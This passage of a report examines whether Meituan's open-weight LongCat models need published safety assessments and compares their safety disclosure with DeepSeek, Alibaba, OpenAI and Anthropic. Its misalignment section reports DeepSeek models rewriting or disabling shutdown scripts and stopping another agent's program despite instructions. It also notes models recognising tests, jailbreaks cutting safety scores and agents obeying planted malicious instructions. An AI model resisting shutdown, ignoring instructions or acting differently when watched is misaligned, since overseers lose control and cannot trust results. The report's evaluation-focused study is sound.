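Finally, the developer compares the results with the thresholds and decides whether and how to release the model. It could publish the parameters, offer the model only through its own service, or delay or cancel the release. A useful published assessment explains this decision and gives enough evidence for outsiders to question it, even if it leaves out dangerous details.

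Companies often put their thresholds in a separate safety framework that covers all their models. Neither the main text of the 2601 report nor the LongCat-2.0 card mentions one. This is weak evidence that Meituan has neither a framework nor a public safety commitment, because either could appear in another document. It is also unclear whether an outside organisation has tested LongCat for dangerous capabilities.

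### Does LongCat need one?

The argument for an assessment starts with Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.5 falls between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on many benchmarks. Anthropic released those two models in May and July 2026, according to 财新网's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026), so LongCat-2.5 was roughly three to six months behind Anthropic on these benchmarks when it launched in November. It scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of automated tasks (51.8 against 50.3).

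LongCat-2.5's results are weaker on some of the skills closest to hacking. It scored 38.5 on Terminal Bench v4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol but below Opus 5, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). A model that can navigate a large codebase and run commands has some of the skills needed for a cyberattack. But these scores do not show whether it could carry one out, and they provide even less evidence about its capabilities in biology.

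Meituan also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. According to 钛媒体, Meituan released LongCat-2.5's parameters on 10 November, eight days after the launch, so any assessment meant to inform the decision to release them had to be finished by then.

LongCat-2.0 had a much longer trial period. 魏蔚 (2026) reports in 北京商报's *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型* that in late April Meituan anonymously put a preview on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. By the end of June, the preview was among OpenRouter's three most-used models worldwide. It also ranked second to Claude Opus 4.8 by monthly use within Claude Code, a program in which models write and run software.

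The preview was called Owl Alpha, and i-SCOOP gives its reported traffic as about 10.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a month. According to Nugraha, users worked out that it was LongCat, but Meituan did not mention the name Owl Alpha in the launch post or the model card. For about two months, many people let a model act on their computers without an official statement of who had made it, and so without any safety documentation to consult.

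This does not show that the preview was dangerous. Meituan could still withdraw it, and wide use on a hosted service is a good way to find problems before releasing the parameters. Meituan may have studied misuse during those months, but it reports no findings from such a study on the LongCat-2.0 card.

The main argument against requiring an assessment is that LongCat may add little to the existing risk. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If LongCat-2.5 is typical of the leading open-weight models, attackers could already have used closed models with similar skills for about half a year, and defenders have had the same time to find and fix weaknesses with them. The estimate is not specific to Meituan, so LongCat may be further behind.

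The six-month delay is less reassuring than it seems, because an open-weight model can offer similar skills without the monitoring and filters that an attacker has to get past in a closed model. Six months may therefore be the time before those skills become available without supervision. The delay also concerns cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software, and it may help much less against a biological weapon.

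Cost is a better reason to expect limited misuse by individuals. Nugraha calculates that LongCat-2.0 takes up 3.55 terabytes in its full version and 2.05 terabytes in a compressed one. The smallest setup verified to run it uses eight Nvidia B300 chips, which is far beyond a home computer. LongCat-2.5 has the same number of parameters. A criminal group or a government could still rent the hardware and modify the model in private.

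The effect of releasing LongCat therefore depends largely on what it adds to the open-weight models that people can already download. If LongCat raises novices' scores on a biology task by 15 points, releasing it changes little if an older open-weight model already raises them by 14, but a lot if the older model raises them by only 3. Meituan's published benchmarks don't show this difference, because they compare LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-2.5 only with closed models. Meituan could fill the gap with a modest first assessment, removing the refusals from LongCat-2.5 and the strongest earlier open-weight models and then giving them all the same biology and cybersecurity tests. If LongCat did no better than the others, the case for a more expensive assessment would be much weaker.

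## How does LongCat's safety reporting compare with other developers', and are the critics right?

Meituan's closest comparisons are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Both are Chinese companies that release large open-weight models with technical reports written for engineers. The fairest Western comparison is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it can filter requests and withdraw a model, but its documents show how much a developer can publish.

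### Safety in the technical reports

DeepSeek's 2026 technical reports look much like Meituan's from the same year. The contents list of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers architecture, computing infrastructure, training and benchmarks, but has no safety section. DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following, then used more than ten of them to teach one final model. DeepSeek does not name safety among its examples of these fields. The contents list of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has no safety section either, although DeepSeek says in the report that the model can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks.

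Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for "alignment", but the tests under that heading measure how well the models follow instructions and write, not how they respond to harmful requests.

Meituan's first two reports, which include a paragraph on the content safety policy and scores in four categories of harm, compare well with these three. The safety coverage in Meituan's later documents is closer to DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, so thin coverage in a technical report does not set Meituan apart. The larger differences are in what the other companies have published elsewhere.

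### Content safety and adversarial testing

DeepSeek published a detailed account of content safety when its paper on the R1 reasoning model appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. The company tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in many languages, and against adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). It concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when a separate system screened conversations. It also warned that users could remove a public model's protections by training it further. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks but not Meituan's tests, because Meituan's test queries are private.

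Alibaba took a different approach by releasing Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that label each prompt or answer in other models' conversations as safe, controversial or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The "controversial" label lets a company decide how strict to be, which helps with the kind of policy disagreement that probably lowered Western models' scores on Meituan's test. A business that hosts LongCat could run Qwen3Guard alongside it. But even if Qwen3Guard works well, that isn't evidence that the main Qwen models are cautious without it.

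More recently, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the guardrails. Meituan has published no comparable test, so it is unclear whether LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which scored 93.7 for harmful requests, has a similar weakness.

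### Dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the kind of test that matters most for an open-weight model. OpenAI assumed that attackers would modify the parameters, so before the release it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on them. Outside experts reviewed the method. The modified versions did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" in its safety framework. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

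OpenAI described the tests and the outcome in general terms, so it could publish this evidence without giving away dangerous details.

DeepSeek has no equivalent document of its own, but it paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro. Concordia AI says that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which a model acts outside human oversight. It compares V4 Pro with an earlier version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

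V4 Pro was below the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas, but it could still help users find and exploit software weaknesses. It could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and could make some laboratory troubleshooting easier for people with less knowledge.

Concordia AI, however, tested the model through an online service without modifying its parameters. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what a determined attacker could do after downloading the model. This gap matters in practice. In November 2026, the hosting company Prime Intellect disclosed that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model on its service with a publicly available copy that had lost almost all its refusals but none of its measured ability.

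Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 goes further in biology. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific tasks. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the exercise's submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

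Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that it is unclear what result would have shown that it had. Evaluation figures are less useful if readers cannot tell what result would have changed the developer's decision.

### Misalignment

Two Chinese groups have tested whether DeepSeek's models resist being shut down. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that received no money from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations of the newer V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

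The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had not learned that a shutdown takes priority. That is easier to correct than a stable goal of staying on, but instructions do not always work. In another test, V4.1 Flash stopped a second agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with the program.

Both groups caution that the models often seemed to recognise the tests, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use. The results are not direct evidence about LongCat, but Meituan could run a shutdown test with little effort to find out whether its own models have a similar problem.

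Anthropic's card has a much wider set of misalignment tests. The sections that Mowshowitz lists cover cheating during training, impossible tasks, escapes from restricted computing environments, and honesty. They also include testing by the British government's AI Security Institute. Elsewhere, the card covers a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on the model's capabilities.

The table compares the work each company has made public, including work by outside groups. Where an entry is "None known", tests may still have taken place. The Qwen column is based on two 2025 reports, and Alibaba may have published more about newer models.

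| | Meituan (LongCat) | DeepSeek | Alibaba (Qwen3) | OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Anthropic (Claude 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | One paragraph on policy and data, 2025 | Described for R1, 2025 | Experiment with a small model | Described | Summary of training |
| Content safety scores | Private test, 2025 | Private and public tests, 2025 | For the filter models | Yes, including public tests | Yes |
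| Adversarial testing | None known | Yes, 2025 and 2026 | None known for the main models | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | None known | Yes, by Concordia AI, 2026 | None known | Yes, including modified versions | Yes |
| Misalignment | None known | Yes, by outside groups, 2026 | None known | No dedicated section | Yes |
| Outside review or testing | One study of political censorship | Several | Several public benchmarks | Experts reviewed the method | METR and the AI Security Institute |

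### What the critics measured

The best-known criticism comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies from A to F. Its July edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but not Meituan.

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and used a survey to fill in gaps. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a four-point scale, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

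This method rewards disclosure as well as good practice, so a company that tested its models carefully but kept the results private could do badly. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades, although Alibaba didn't answer either and avoided an F. DeepSeek's July grade came four months before Concordia AI published its assessment, so the grade is out of date on one important point.

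The grades therefore support criticism of weak disclosure, but not of Chinese companies in particular. Z.ai, which is Chinese, completed the survey, while two Western companies did not. The grades do not cover Meituan, and it would be a mistake to give it DeepSeek's. A reviewer applying the same method to Meituan would find the 2025 safety scores but, as far as is known, no dangerous-capability tests.

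The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models themselves. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, agents based on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's list of updates also includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Meituan does not appear in the list, but the list is not a complete record of CAISI's work.

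CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and has an obvious national interest. It presented DeepSeek's shortcomings partly as a risk to American national security. Its main findings also included the growing use of Chinese models, which is more a commercial concern than a safety one. Readers have reason to check which models and tests it chose.

But the central complaint about safeguards does not depend on CAISI, because Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that was working for DeepSeek, also found weak resistance to jailbreaks. It tested a newer model by different methods, so its results do not confirm CAISI's exact figures, but they make the problem hard to dismiss as American bias.

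Developers also have an interest in how their models compare. In its V4 report, DeepSeek estimated from reasoning benchmarks that its best model was three to six months behind the leading ones. CAISI used a broader set of tests and put the same model about eight months behind. Each estimate suits the organization that made it, but the difference in tests may explain the gap. Meituan's comparisons between LongCat-2.5 and Claude deserve the same caution because Meituan chose the benchmarks.

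Concordia AI argues more generally, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks. Its AI Safety in China newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control was stagnating. If that is right, content safety scores like Meituan's cover the area that has improved more.

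### Safety work that companies do not publish

Companies in China report some safety testing to regulators without publishing it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer people in China a service that could influence public opinion. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what to check. Meituan's assistants serve the Chinese public, so the company has probably done some of this work.

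TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. Meituan may therefore have measured over-refusal for regulators, even though it has published no over-refusal score.

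This is a good reply to the claim that Meituan has done no content safety testing beyond its published scores, but it is weaker on dangerous capabilities, which refusal tests do not measure. The rules also concern services in China, while LongCat's parameters are available worldwide, and a private filing does not help users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Brazil, decide whether to use the model.

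Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counts among the main developments of early 2025. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments covering adversarial testing and transparency, organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. It is unclear whether Meituan has signed these or any similar commitments. Signing would not show that Meituan had tested LongCat, but outsiders could then hold the company to its promise.

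### What outsiders can do with a published assessment

A long safety document does not prove that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on the risk that misaligned models could cause serious harm. Its argument relies on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage.

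Anthropic also lists ways this argument could fail, for example that its models might have stronger covert abilities, or might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Outsiders can examine each step of the argument because Anthropic has set it out.

Critics can also dispute a developer's published decisions. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Mowshowitz rejects that decision, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. No such decision about LongCat is known, so critics have nothing comparable to examine.

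Published results also let readers notice what is missing. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a figure from the Claude 5.2 system card. Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognised a test and that this affected its behaviour in 43% of the transcripts from one set of alignment tests, compared with 35% for the previous Mythos model. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, so readers do not know how far to discount the good results.

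Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat, a problem Meituan shares. But it found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did, in the cards it reviewed, about comparisons between models and about test material that had leaked into training data.

The critics are right that missing assessments deprive outsiders of this kind of check, and the criticism applies to Meituan even though the main indices don't cover the company. But they would be wrong to infer that LongCat is more dangerous than a model with a long system card. Meituan could answer much of the criticism without publishing as much as Anthropic, by commissioning an assessment on the terms DeepSeek accepted and adding a test of modified parameters like OpenAI's. Outside groups can already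 download LongCat and run many of the same tests themselves.
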